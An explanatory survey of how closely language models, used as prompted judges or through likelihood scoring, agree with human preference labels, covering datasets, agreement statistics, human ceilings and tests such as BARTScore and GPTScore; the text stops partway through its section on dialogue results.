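# Zero-shot and few-shot agreement of language models with human preference labels

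## Preference labels and the models asked to predict them

A preference label records which of two responses to a request a person judged better, or how good they judged a single response to be. Companies and universities collect these labels to train and test language models. A language model can also predict the labels. Researchers show it a pair of responses, ask which one the person preferred, and count how often its answer matches the label.

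One such pair comes from the data in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Two assistants were asked for four catchy but scientifically accurate headlines about a discovery in renewable bio-energy, with care over the ethics of such energy sources. Assistant A's headlines were long and mentioned the ethics. Assistant B's were short and plain, such as "Bio-Energy Breakthrough Gives Hope to Earth's Future". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, favoured A because B's headlines left the ethics out. The human labeller chose B or a tie, so GPT-4's prediction was wrong. When the researchers showed labellers GPT-4's explanation in cases like this, the labellers called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice in 34% of cases. A label therefore records one person's choice on one occasion, and the same person might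 choose differently after hearing an argument.

### How people give labels

Most labels are choices between responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked people to rate texts with an absolute number, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. The team then asked them to pick the best of four texts, which also spreads the effort of reading the request over more options. Later projects mostly show people two responses.

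Ratings survive where researchers want to know what is good or bad about a text. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had people score summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- coherence: whether the sentences build on one another
- consistency: whether the facts follow from the article
- fluency: whether each sentence is well formed
- relevance: whether the summary picks out the important content

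These aspects are hard to rate separately. One summary was factually correct but repeated a word, in the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". Experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency on average. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, gave it 3.2 and 2.8, as if they considered the repetition partly a factual error. Across the whole dataset, the crowd workers' scores were similar on every aspect, and their averages had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports that annotators using the same four aspects hardly agreed, and it cut the list to coherence and consistency. Ratings can be turned into preferences by treating the higher-scored of two summaries as the preferred one, but those preferences are only as reliable as the scores.

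People often find neither response better. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to handle this when a model is the judge, all of which are also used in human labelling: a forced choice between two options, a third option for a tie, or separate options for "both good" and "both bad". Some projects also record confidence. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a 9-point scale running from certainty that one summary is better to certainty that the other is. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recorded the strength of each preference, discarded the weakest and treated the rest alike. A forced choice keeps pairs on which a person more or less guessed, while dropping the weakest preferences removes many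 of these pairs and should make the remaining labels easier for a model to predict.

Preference labels also depend on who the labellers are and how researchers chose them. Stiennon and colleagues hired people through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, trained them, kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the poorest performers. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested 34 crowd workers on 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. Labels gathered this way partly reflect the researchers' preferences. Bai and colleagues selected workers by how well they wrote and mostly let them decide what "helpful" means. They did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, so a model could match those labels perfectly only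 by choosing the same responses.

### The datasets that recur

Two of the common datasets concern summaries. OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, from Stiennon and colleagues, contain 64,832 pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts, and most pairs have a label from only one person. About two thirds of the posts in the underlying collection are about relationships. SummEval contains summaries of 100 news articles by 16 summarization models. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary. In a second round, the experts revisited scores that were far from a colleague's while seeing the others' scores, so their final ratings are not independent.

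Crowd workers created Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, released by Bai and colleagues, by chatting with an AI assistant and picking one of two replies at each turn. The set has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness part, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply, so researchers must reverse those choices before treating them as preferences.

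The Alpaca comparisons, from Dubois and colleagues, cover 10,000 instructions. Both responses in a pair come from the same small model and differ only because the model samples words partly at random. Many pairs are therefore close in quality, but the crowd workers could not mark a tie.

Zheng and colleagues built the remaining two. MT-bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots their own question, vote, and only then learn the chatbots' names. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, all from unpaid, untrained and unscreened users.

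### Which training stages use preference labels

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could follow, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the model that fix its behaviour) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

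p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Stiennon and colleagues' models were trained in this way on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, and its training does not reward it for doing what a user asks.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the sequence of later training stages that many developers have since followed. They began with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, and a team of about 40 contractors. In supervised instruction tuning, the contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 requests, and the model learned to reproduce them.

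Next the contractors ranked several model outputs for the same request, over about 33,000 requests, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that gives a response a single number, its score. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to request x. For a pair y₁ and y₀, the reward model's probability that a person prefers y₁ is

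P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so a single score means nothing on its own. Bai and colleagues call this kind of model a preference model.

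The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tuned model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the tuned model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its supervised version, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. People don't label any responses at this stage, but their earlier labels affect the tuned model through the reward model's scores.

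Preference labels are therefore used to train the reward model, and they influence the assistant through reinforcement learning. The earlier stages are mostly free of them, but a base model learns from web text, which can contain published datasets. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, checked GPT-3 for leaked test questions and found that leaks had little effect on most benchmark scores but may have inflated a few. Supervised tuning on written demonstrations involves no comparisons, though it shows the model what the contractors think a good response looks like. Some supervised tuning uses preference labels directly: one of the methods that Dubois and colleagues tested continues supervised training on the preferred response from each pair. Labels can also influence a model indirectly. Zheng and colleagues made their model Vicuna by training a base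 model on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already tuned with human feedback. A model described only as "instruction-tuned" may therefore have been exposed to people's preferences or not.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and the two kinds of prediction

Brown and colleagues defined the terms zero-shot and few-shot for GPT-3 according to what the prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt describes the task in ordinary language and includes no worked examples. A few-shot prompt also includes some examples with their answers, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, and the model's weights stay unchanged. For preference prediction, an example is a pair of responses and the label a person gave the pair.

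Writers have used "zero-shot" inconsistently. Brown and colleagues noted that it was sometimes used for any method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, even with examples in the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues used it that way for base models prompted with sample summaries, which Brown and colleagues would call few-shot.

"Zero-shot" and "few-shot" describe how many labelled examples a model is given in its prompt, not how it was trained. GPT-4 judged the bio-energy headlines without any labelled examples, so its prediction was zero-shot. But one reason Zheng and colleagues give for using such models as judges is that developers have often trained them with RLHF, so they already fit human preferences. A zero-shot prediction from a tuned model can therefore rest on many human comparisons other than those in the test.

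Researchers get a prediction from a language model in one of two ways. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the responses and predicts that people will prefer the more probable one. A prompted judge is a model that receives the request and the responses as text and generates either a choice of the better response or a score for a response.

### Why it matters whether the predictions match

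Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, or $300 per 1,000, against $12 per 1,000 for labels from a pool of prompted models. They also used the same reinforcement learning procedure to train one model on human labels and another on GPT-4's labels, then measured how often people preferred each model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of the time. Training on human labels raised this to 55%, and training on GPT-4's labels raised it to 50%, about half the gain.

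Evaluation is the other practical use. A developer comparing many versions of a chatbot cannot pay people to judge each one, so Zheng and colleagues proposed using prompted models as judges instead. A judge can be wrong about many individual pairs and still be useful for this purpose if it ranks the systems correctly. Dubois and colleagues ranked training methods once with simulated labels throughout and once with human labels, and the two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

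The source of the judge's preferences does not matter for either of these purposes, but it does matter for the more theoretical question of whether learning to predict text already teaches a model what raters like. Base models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including people's opinions of other people's writing, and may learn to recognize quality from it. If they do, later tuning is largely elicitation, meaning that it gets the model to use something it already represents. If they do not, the labels have to teach the model what raters like, and developers can save less on them. GPT-4's agreement with people cannot settle the question, because OpenAI had tuned it on human preferences before anyone asked it to judge, so the evidence has to come from base models.

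## How to measure agreement and how high it could go

The simplest measure of how well a model predicts preference labels is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two sources of labels give the same answer. A rate of 70% can be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often guesses would match the labels and how often people agree with each other. Researchers also compute the rate in different ways, and some prefer other statistics.

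### The statistics on a small example

The invented table below contains a person's and a model's scores for four responses to each of two requests.

| Request | Response | Person's score (1–5) | Model's score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | B | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | C | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | D | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | D | 3 | 7 |

Each request has four responses, which make six pairs, so the two requests give 12 pairs. In each pair, the preferred response is the one with the higher score. The person scored B and D equally for both requests, so two pairs are ties. In the other ten pairs, the model preferred the same response as the person eight times. It disagreed with the person only on A against C, for both requests.

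If we drop the ties, the agreement rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. If we keep them as a third possible answer, the rate is 8 out of 12, or 67%, because the model never gives equal scores and so misses every tie. Some researchers give half a point for each tie, which makes 9 out of 12, or 75%. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if both projects treated ties the same way.

Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement rate for chance:

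κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate we would expect if the person and the model each kept their own proportions of answers but gave them at random. In the ten pairs without ties, each preferred the first-listed response five times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. With the ties kept, it is 0.43.

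For choices between two responses in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. Chance agreement can be much higher for other labels. For example, two people who each answer "no" to 90% of questions would agree 82% of the time by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

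Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ, whoever gave them. The ten pairs without ties have 20 labels, ten for the response listed first and ten for the other. After we draw one label, 10 of the remaining 19 differ from it, so expected disagreement is 10/19, or 0.53. Observed disagreement is 0.2, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53 = 0.62. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha can handle any number of labellers and items that some of them skipped, so it is common for crowd-sourced data.

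Rank correlation is better suited to scores than to choices. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank, gives tied scores their average rank, and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. In the table it is 0.74 within each request but only 0.06 across all eight responses, because the model scored every response to request 2 above every response to request 1 and the person did not.

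A preference label only compares responses to the same request, so predicting it depends on the correlation between model and human scores within each request. A correlation over the whole dataset can overstate how well the model predicts preferences. If the model and the human raters both score all responses to easy requests highly, this correlation will be high even if the model cannot tell which response to a given request is better.

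### The human ceiling

People disagree, so no predictor can match all of their labels. The human ceiling is the highest agreement with individual human labels that any predictor could reach. It can differ widely from human-human agreement, the rate at which two people give the same label, though researchers often treat the two as the same.

Suppose that on every pair each person independently picks the more popular response with probability q. Two people agree when both pick it or neither does:

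human-human agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two people agree 73% of the time, as they do on some of the Reddit summaries, q is about 0.84. A predictor that always picks the more popular response would then match a single label 84% of the time. This is 11 percentage points more often than a second person would match it, because the second person's choice is as noisy as the first's.

Suppose instead that people are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two people agree on all the unanimous pairs and on half of the others, so agreement of 73% means that 46% of pairs are unanimous. A perfect predictor also matches the labels on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, so the maximum score is 73%.

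All other mixtures of easy and contested pairs fall between these two. For a given pair, let x = 2q − 1, which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Two people then agree with probability (1 + x²)/2, and a perfect predictor matches one person with probability (1 + x)/2. We can compute the average of x² over the dataset from human-human agreement, but the ceiling depends on the average of x, which can lie anywhere from the average of x² to the square root of that average.

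| Human-human agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | 67% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |
| 89% | 89% | 94% |

The calculation assumes that labellers choose independently and come from the same pool, and that the predictor has no information about who gave which label. A predictor with data on each person's habits could do better.

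Human-human agreement alone therefore does not determine how high a model's agreement could go, and a model that exceeds it is not necessarily a better judge than people are. GPT-4 matched people on 85% of MT-bench comparisons where people matched each other on 81%, and Google's PaLM 2 reached 78% on the Reddit summaries, but a model could reach either rate just by predicting the popular choice, which may be wrong, for instance when most labellers miss a factual error. If a model exceeds human-human agreement and the difference is not a sampling error, then on some pairs most people, but not all, prefer the same answer.

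### Reddit summaries and Alpaca comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on the Reddit summaries after dropping every comparison on which either side was indifferent. When the same small model had written both summaries, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. In the data used for training, two labellers agreed 72% of the time.

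Agreement varied widely around these averages. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. So some of the disagreement came from oversight rather than taste, although people who discuss a comparison also influence each other.

Data from the same project help estimate the ceiling. Some pairs had labels from three people, and using the majority label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally contested, agreement would be expected to rise to about 78%. If every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, agreement would stay at 72%, because a majority of three would be no better than a single labeller. The result is much closer to the equally contested case, for which the ceiling is about 83%. The majority of three is itself a predictor, so the ceiling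 for the researchers' labels on these pairs should be at least about 77%. These estimates are rough because Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for this subset.

For the Alpaca comparisons, Dubois and colleagues compared one person with the majority of three others and found 66% agreement. Two single people probably agree less often than that, although elsewhere in the paper the team describes the figure as agreement between humans. Under the assumptions used above, human-human agreement would be between 61% and 66%, and the ceiling for single labels between 66% and 74%. This is lower than for the Reddit summaries, partly because the team kept close calls. About 18% of the votes were for a response that was only "slightly better", and the team counted them like any other vote, whereas Stiennon and colleagues dropped indifferent answers.

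Dubois and colleagues used a pool of prompted models as simulated labellers. The pool matched the majority 65% of the time, and their best single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. AlpacaEval, a tool that ranks chatbots with a prompted judge, has a similar comparison on about 650 pairs with four human labels each. Its developers compared each person's label with the most common label among the other three, and did the same for the models. People scored 65.7% and the best GPT-4 judge 69.2%. The sampling error on each rate is almost 2 points, and the GPT-4 judge scored highest of many that the developers tried on the same labels, so its lead over people may be smaller than it looks.

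A rule that always picks the longer response scored 62.2% on the same test, only 3.5 points below a person. Matching people about as well as another person does is therefore a low standard on this dataset. The rule does much worse at ranking chatbots. Its ranking correlated at only 0.27 with the human ranking, whereas text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, reached 0.85 despite matching just 64.1% of the majority labels. Random errors on single pairs tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a constant preference for length does not. The ranking included only nine chatbots, so both correlations are imprecise.

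### Persuasive arguments and rule violations

People agree even less about what is persuasive. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, showed 288 online participants pairs of arguments for a ban on single-use plastics and required them to choose one from each pair. Each participant saw 10 pairs from a pool of 50, so each pair received about 58 labels. Any two participants who judged the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time on average, with an alpha of 0.118. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs.

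The 16-point gap between the two rates may overstate the model's lead, because the rates have different targets. The majority choice of 58 people is a much steadier target than one person's choice. According to the table of ceilings, a typical participant would have matched the majority between 56% and 67% of the time, so the model's lead over a participant on the same target is between 5 and 16 points. The pool is also small. The model matched the majority on 36 of 50 pairs (72%), with a sampling error of about 6 points. No predictor could have scored much above 67% against the labels of single participants.

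Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, studied a task with clearer criteria. People and models read a chatbot's reply and decided whether it broke a given rule, such as a rule against flattering the user or inventing a personal life. The labels are yes-or-no judgments of single replies rather than preferences between two, but model and human labels can be compared in the same way. Six people worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled its own set of 30 replies. The two people in a pair agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). The difference is two replies in 90, and agreement within the three pairs ranged from 83.3% to 96.7%, so the study is too small to show whether the model agreed with people less often than they agreed with each other.

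A second study by the same team had 180 replies, 20 for each of nine rules, and the gap was wider:

| | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 0.44 |

On flattery, people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the three models agreed with people only 65% to 70% of the time. So a model can come close to human-human agreement overall and still be much worse on one kind of judgement. The ranking of the three models also needs some caution, because the researchers revised the wording of the rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading.

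The choice of judge hardly affected how the chatbots ranked. Huang and colleagues had all three models judge about 90,000 replies. Each pair of models agreed on 74% to 86% of replies, but their chatbot rankings correlated at 0.96 or higher. GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 for every chatbot, and a judge that is stricter with every chatbot changes their scores much more than their order.

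### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Comparing a model's agreement rate with a human one leaves open how small a gap is small enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items, and it has five steps:

1. Set one person aside and treat the others' labels as the standard.
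2. For each item, find the share of the others who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. A draw counts for both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin ε, which allows for the model being cheaper.
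5. Repeat this for every person, correct for running several tests, and pass the model if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the person set aside chose A and the other three people chose A, A and B. If the model chose A, it and the person each match two of the three, so they draw. If the model chose B, it matches only one, so the person wins.

The margin makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for people with some training and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass against experts with a rate in step 3 almost 20 points lower than theirs.

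The advantage probability is the model's rate in step 3, averaged over all the people. It is the chance that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. Calderon and colleagues proved that a judge that always gives the majority answer scores the maximum of 1, so a model scores well by predicting the group and gets no credit for being right when the majority is wrong.

Advantage probabilities look high because draws count in the model's favor. GPT-5-mini's was 0.841 in the persuasion study, but a judge that chose by coin flip would get about 0.7. It would lose only when it chose the less popular argument and the person had chosen the more popular one, which would happen about 30% of the time.

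Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. In many cases at least one model passed, but with zero-shot prompts none passed on the full MT-bench or SummEval data. The MT-bench result is weak evidence against the models because most pairs had labels from only two people, so after the researchers set one aside, a single label remained as the standard. On SummEval, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with people's scores, and those of Mistral, a much smaller model, had a correlation of only 0.12. Yet Mistral had the higher advantage probability, 0.62 against 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attributed this partly to the uneven spread of the human scores. When most human scores are alike, a model can stay close to them without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

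In many preference datasets, no fixed group of people labels every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for these datasets that needs only three or more labels per item, from any annotators. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha (α) before and after. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the samples, the replacement increases disagreement (1 − α) by less than 10%.

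Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the prompt told the model to reason before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When they counted a combination as passing if any of up to five kinds of prompt succeeded, 95 passed, though that gives each model several attempts. Results depended heavily on the dataset. On MultiPref, a set of preference labels for chatbot responses, alpha between people was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, and replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

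One dataset, a collection of photographs, has known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test picks out accurate models. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. Preference labels have no known correct answers, and neither test can detect mistakes that a model shares with people. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all annotators together, but three of them failed when compared with Latino annotators alone.

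Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other, because bad labels can then hardly lower the agreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when alpha between people was above 0.1, but it began to pass below that. Omar and colleagues advise using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2, or about 60% agreement when people choose between two responses. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below this threshold, as do the labels in the persuasion study.

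## Scoring a text by how probable the model finds it

Likelihood scoring uses only the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of each response, and combines them into a score. The model does not need to follow instructions, so the method works on base models as well as tuned ones.

### Sums and means

The product of the token probabilities is tiny for all but the shortest texts, so researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged. A token's log-probability is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as that probability falls.

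Suppose a question has two possible answers. The first has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The second has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.6.

| | Four-token answer | Eight-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −3.00 | −4.09 |
| Mean log-probability per token | −0.75 | −0.51 |

Each extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so the sum favours short texts even when each token of a longer text is easier to predict. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, known as length normalisation, removes this penalty, and the longer text then scores higher.

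The choice matters because people often prefer longer responses, while a summed score nearly always picks the shorter one when two responses differ greatly in length. On the AlpacaEval labels, always picking the shorter response would match the labels only about 38% of the time.

### BARTScore

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, proposed using these probabilities to evaluate machine-written text. The standard metrics of the time, such as ROUGE, compare a text with a reference that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. Yuan and colleagues instead took BART, a model that had learned to restore damaged text, and calculated

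BARTScore = Σ wₜ × log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here y is the text being scored, x is the text the model reads first, and wₜ is the weight of token t. Neither the calculation nor BART's training uses human ratings.

What the score measures depends on which texts are x and y. With the source document as x and the summary as y, it measures how easily the summary follows from the document. Yuan and colleagues used this direction to assess factual accuracy, coherence and fluency. With a human reference as x and the text being scored as y, it measures how well the text matches the reference. With the text as x and the reference as y, it measures how much of the reference someone could recover from the text. Averaging the last two scores takes both into account.

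Yuan and colleagues weighted every token equally, which could produce either a sum or a mean. Their code, *bart_score.py*, divides by the number of tokens, so BARTScore is a mean.

The method did better than the leading metrics in 16 of 22 tests on translations, summaries and descriptions generated from data. It was also sensitive to small changes in wording. Adding the phrase "such as" to the translated text raised the correlation with human judgments of German–English translation by 3 percentage points, though the phrase has nothing to do with translation quality. The team chose the prompt using the previous year's data and then applied it to the new data, so the gain is probably not due to chance.

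### GPTScore's formula and template

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, applied the idea to larger models and added an instruction that names the quality of interest:

GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σ wₜ × log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S))

The text under evaluation is h. The template T combines a description of the task (d), a definition of the aspect (a), such as fluency, and the source or reference text (S). To score the fluency of a news summary, the researchers build a prompt in four parts:

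1. The instruction "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text:"
2. The article
3. The marker "Tl;dr", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which often comes before a summary on Reddit
4. The summary under evaluation

The model reads all four parts without generating any text, and only the tokens of the summary count towards the score. To score coherence, the researchers replace "fluent and grammatical" with "coherent" and run the model again. If naming the aspect has the intended effect, a disjointed but grammatical summary should lose more probability under the second instruction than under the first.

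Fu and colleagues also say that they treat each token equally, which could mean that GPTScore is either a sum or a mean. A mean is more likely, since Pengfei Liu worked on both GPTScore and BARTScore, and BARTScore's description has the same ambiguity.

They tested three kinds of prompt: a plain prompt with no instruction, an instructed prompt that names the aspect, and a prompt that adds demonstrations, which are copies of the template filled in with example texts. Unlike the labelled comparisons in few-shot prompts for judges, these demonstrations are examples of the task and not of people's preferences.

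The experiments covered 19 models with between 80 million and 175 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues list nine datasets, including SummEval, translations from Chinese to English, restaurant descriptions and conversations with chatbots. They describe the data as 37 datasets and 22 aspects, but 37 is the number of combinations of dataset and aspect.

Nine of the 19 models are base models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, the similar GPT-J, and five sizes of Meta's OPT. Of the ten tuned models, five are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and five are FLAN-T5 models, which Google tuned on a large collection of tasks written as instructions.

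### Results on summaries

The table shows average Spearman correlations with human scores on SummEval, calculated from the single-model results in *GPTScore*. Fu and colleagues did not test demonstrations on this dataset.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Base models, plain prompt | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Base models, instructed | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
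| Tuned models, plain prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Tuned models, instructed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

These correlations were computed among summaries of the same article and then averaged over articles, so they are directly relevant to preferences. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve without ties, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that the model and the people ordered about 62% of pairs the same way. A correlation of 0.42 would mean about 64%, and ROUGE-1's 0.15 for fluency would mean about 55%. Likelihood scoring is therefore only modestly better than ROUGE and chance.

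Most of the correlation appears with the plain prompt, which gives no instruction and does not mention coherence or fluency. Naming the aspect adds at most 0.03 to either group's average. The score seems to reflect general quality much more than the particular aspect named in the prompt.

The base models come close to the tuned ones. With plain prompts, the largest gap is 0.06, on coherence and fluency, and there is no gap on relevance. Averaged over the four aspects with plain prompts, the tuned GPT-3 model led the OPT model of the same size by 0.04 at 350 million parameters, 0.03 at 1.3 billion and 0.02 at 6.7 billion. With instructions, the lead at 6.7 billion was below 0.01. OpenAI and Meta also trained these models on different text, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of tuning.

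Increasing model size improved the correlation for only some aspects. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, the plain-prompt correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.44 for consistency but fell slightly for coherence, from 0.33 to 0.32.

On NEWSROOM, another set of news summaries, the correlations were far higher, and the base and tuned models did about equally well. With plain prompts, the base models averaged 0.71 for coherence and the tuned models 0.72, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-1. The NEWSROOM summaries come from only seven systems, whose output is easy to rank if they differ widely in quality.

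ROUGE-1 did better on REALSumm, where human raters counted how many pieces of content from a reference summary appeared in each new summary. It reached 0.46, while the 19 models averaged 0.37 with plain prompts and 0.40 with instructions. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, which is close to what the raters did.

### Results on translations and the effect of demonstrations

The translation scores depend on a human reference. The template contains an instruction to rewrite a text, then one of the two English versions, the words "In other words", and the other version. The Chinese original does not appear. The averages, again calculated from the results for single models, are lower than on SummEval:

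| | Accuracy | Fluency | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Base models, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Base models, instructed | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Base models, instructed with demonstrations | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Tuned models, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Tuned models, instructed | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Tuned models, instructed with demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

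Tuning gave no advantage here, and with demonstrations the base models did slightly better on accuracy and overall quality. Fluency had the lowest correlations, which is odd because a model trained to predict text should be good at recognizing fluent sentences. One possible reason is that most of the translations were already fluent, leaving few differences to detect.

Demonstrations helped some models much more than others. Fu and colleagues gave the five GPT-3 models between 0 and 12 demonstrations. For text-davinci-001, the correlation with overall quality rose from 0.33 to 0.39, and the correlation with fluency doubled from 0.09 to 0.18. For text-davinci-003, a later model of the same size that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, going from no demonstrations to 12 changed none of the three correlations by more than 0.01. A single demonstration made the smallest model worse at scoring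 accuracy and fluency, perhaps because it imitated the example too closely.

On the restaurant descriptions, demonstrations raised the average correlations for naturalness and fluency but not for informativeness. This may be because the examples mainly show the model what style to expect. Examples about other restaurants do not help it judge whether a description includes the right facts, since that depends on the data that description is based on.

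### Results on dialogue

For conversations, Fu and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing a question (such as whether the AI's responses are interesting), the options yes and no, and the conversation. The score is the probability of the answer "Yes", not of the chatbot's words. This is closer to prompting a judge than to the likelihood scoring of summaries, although the researchers still read off a probability instead of letting the model write its verdict.

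They ran only the five tuned GPT-3 models. The results for the two largest, averaged over all aspects, were:

| | Whole dialogues | Single turns |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 0.543 | 0.383 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.135 | 0.328 |
| Gap | 0.408 | 0.055 |

Fu and colleagues swap the two gaps in their text and place the large one on single turns, but the figures for the separate aspects support their table. On whole dialogues, text-davinci-003 had negative correlations for diversity and inquisitiveness, so it tended to favour conversations that people rated lower.

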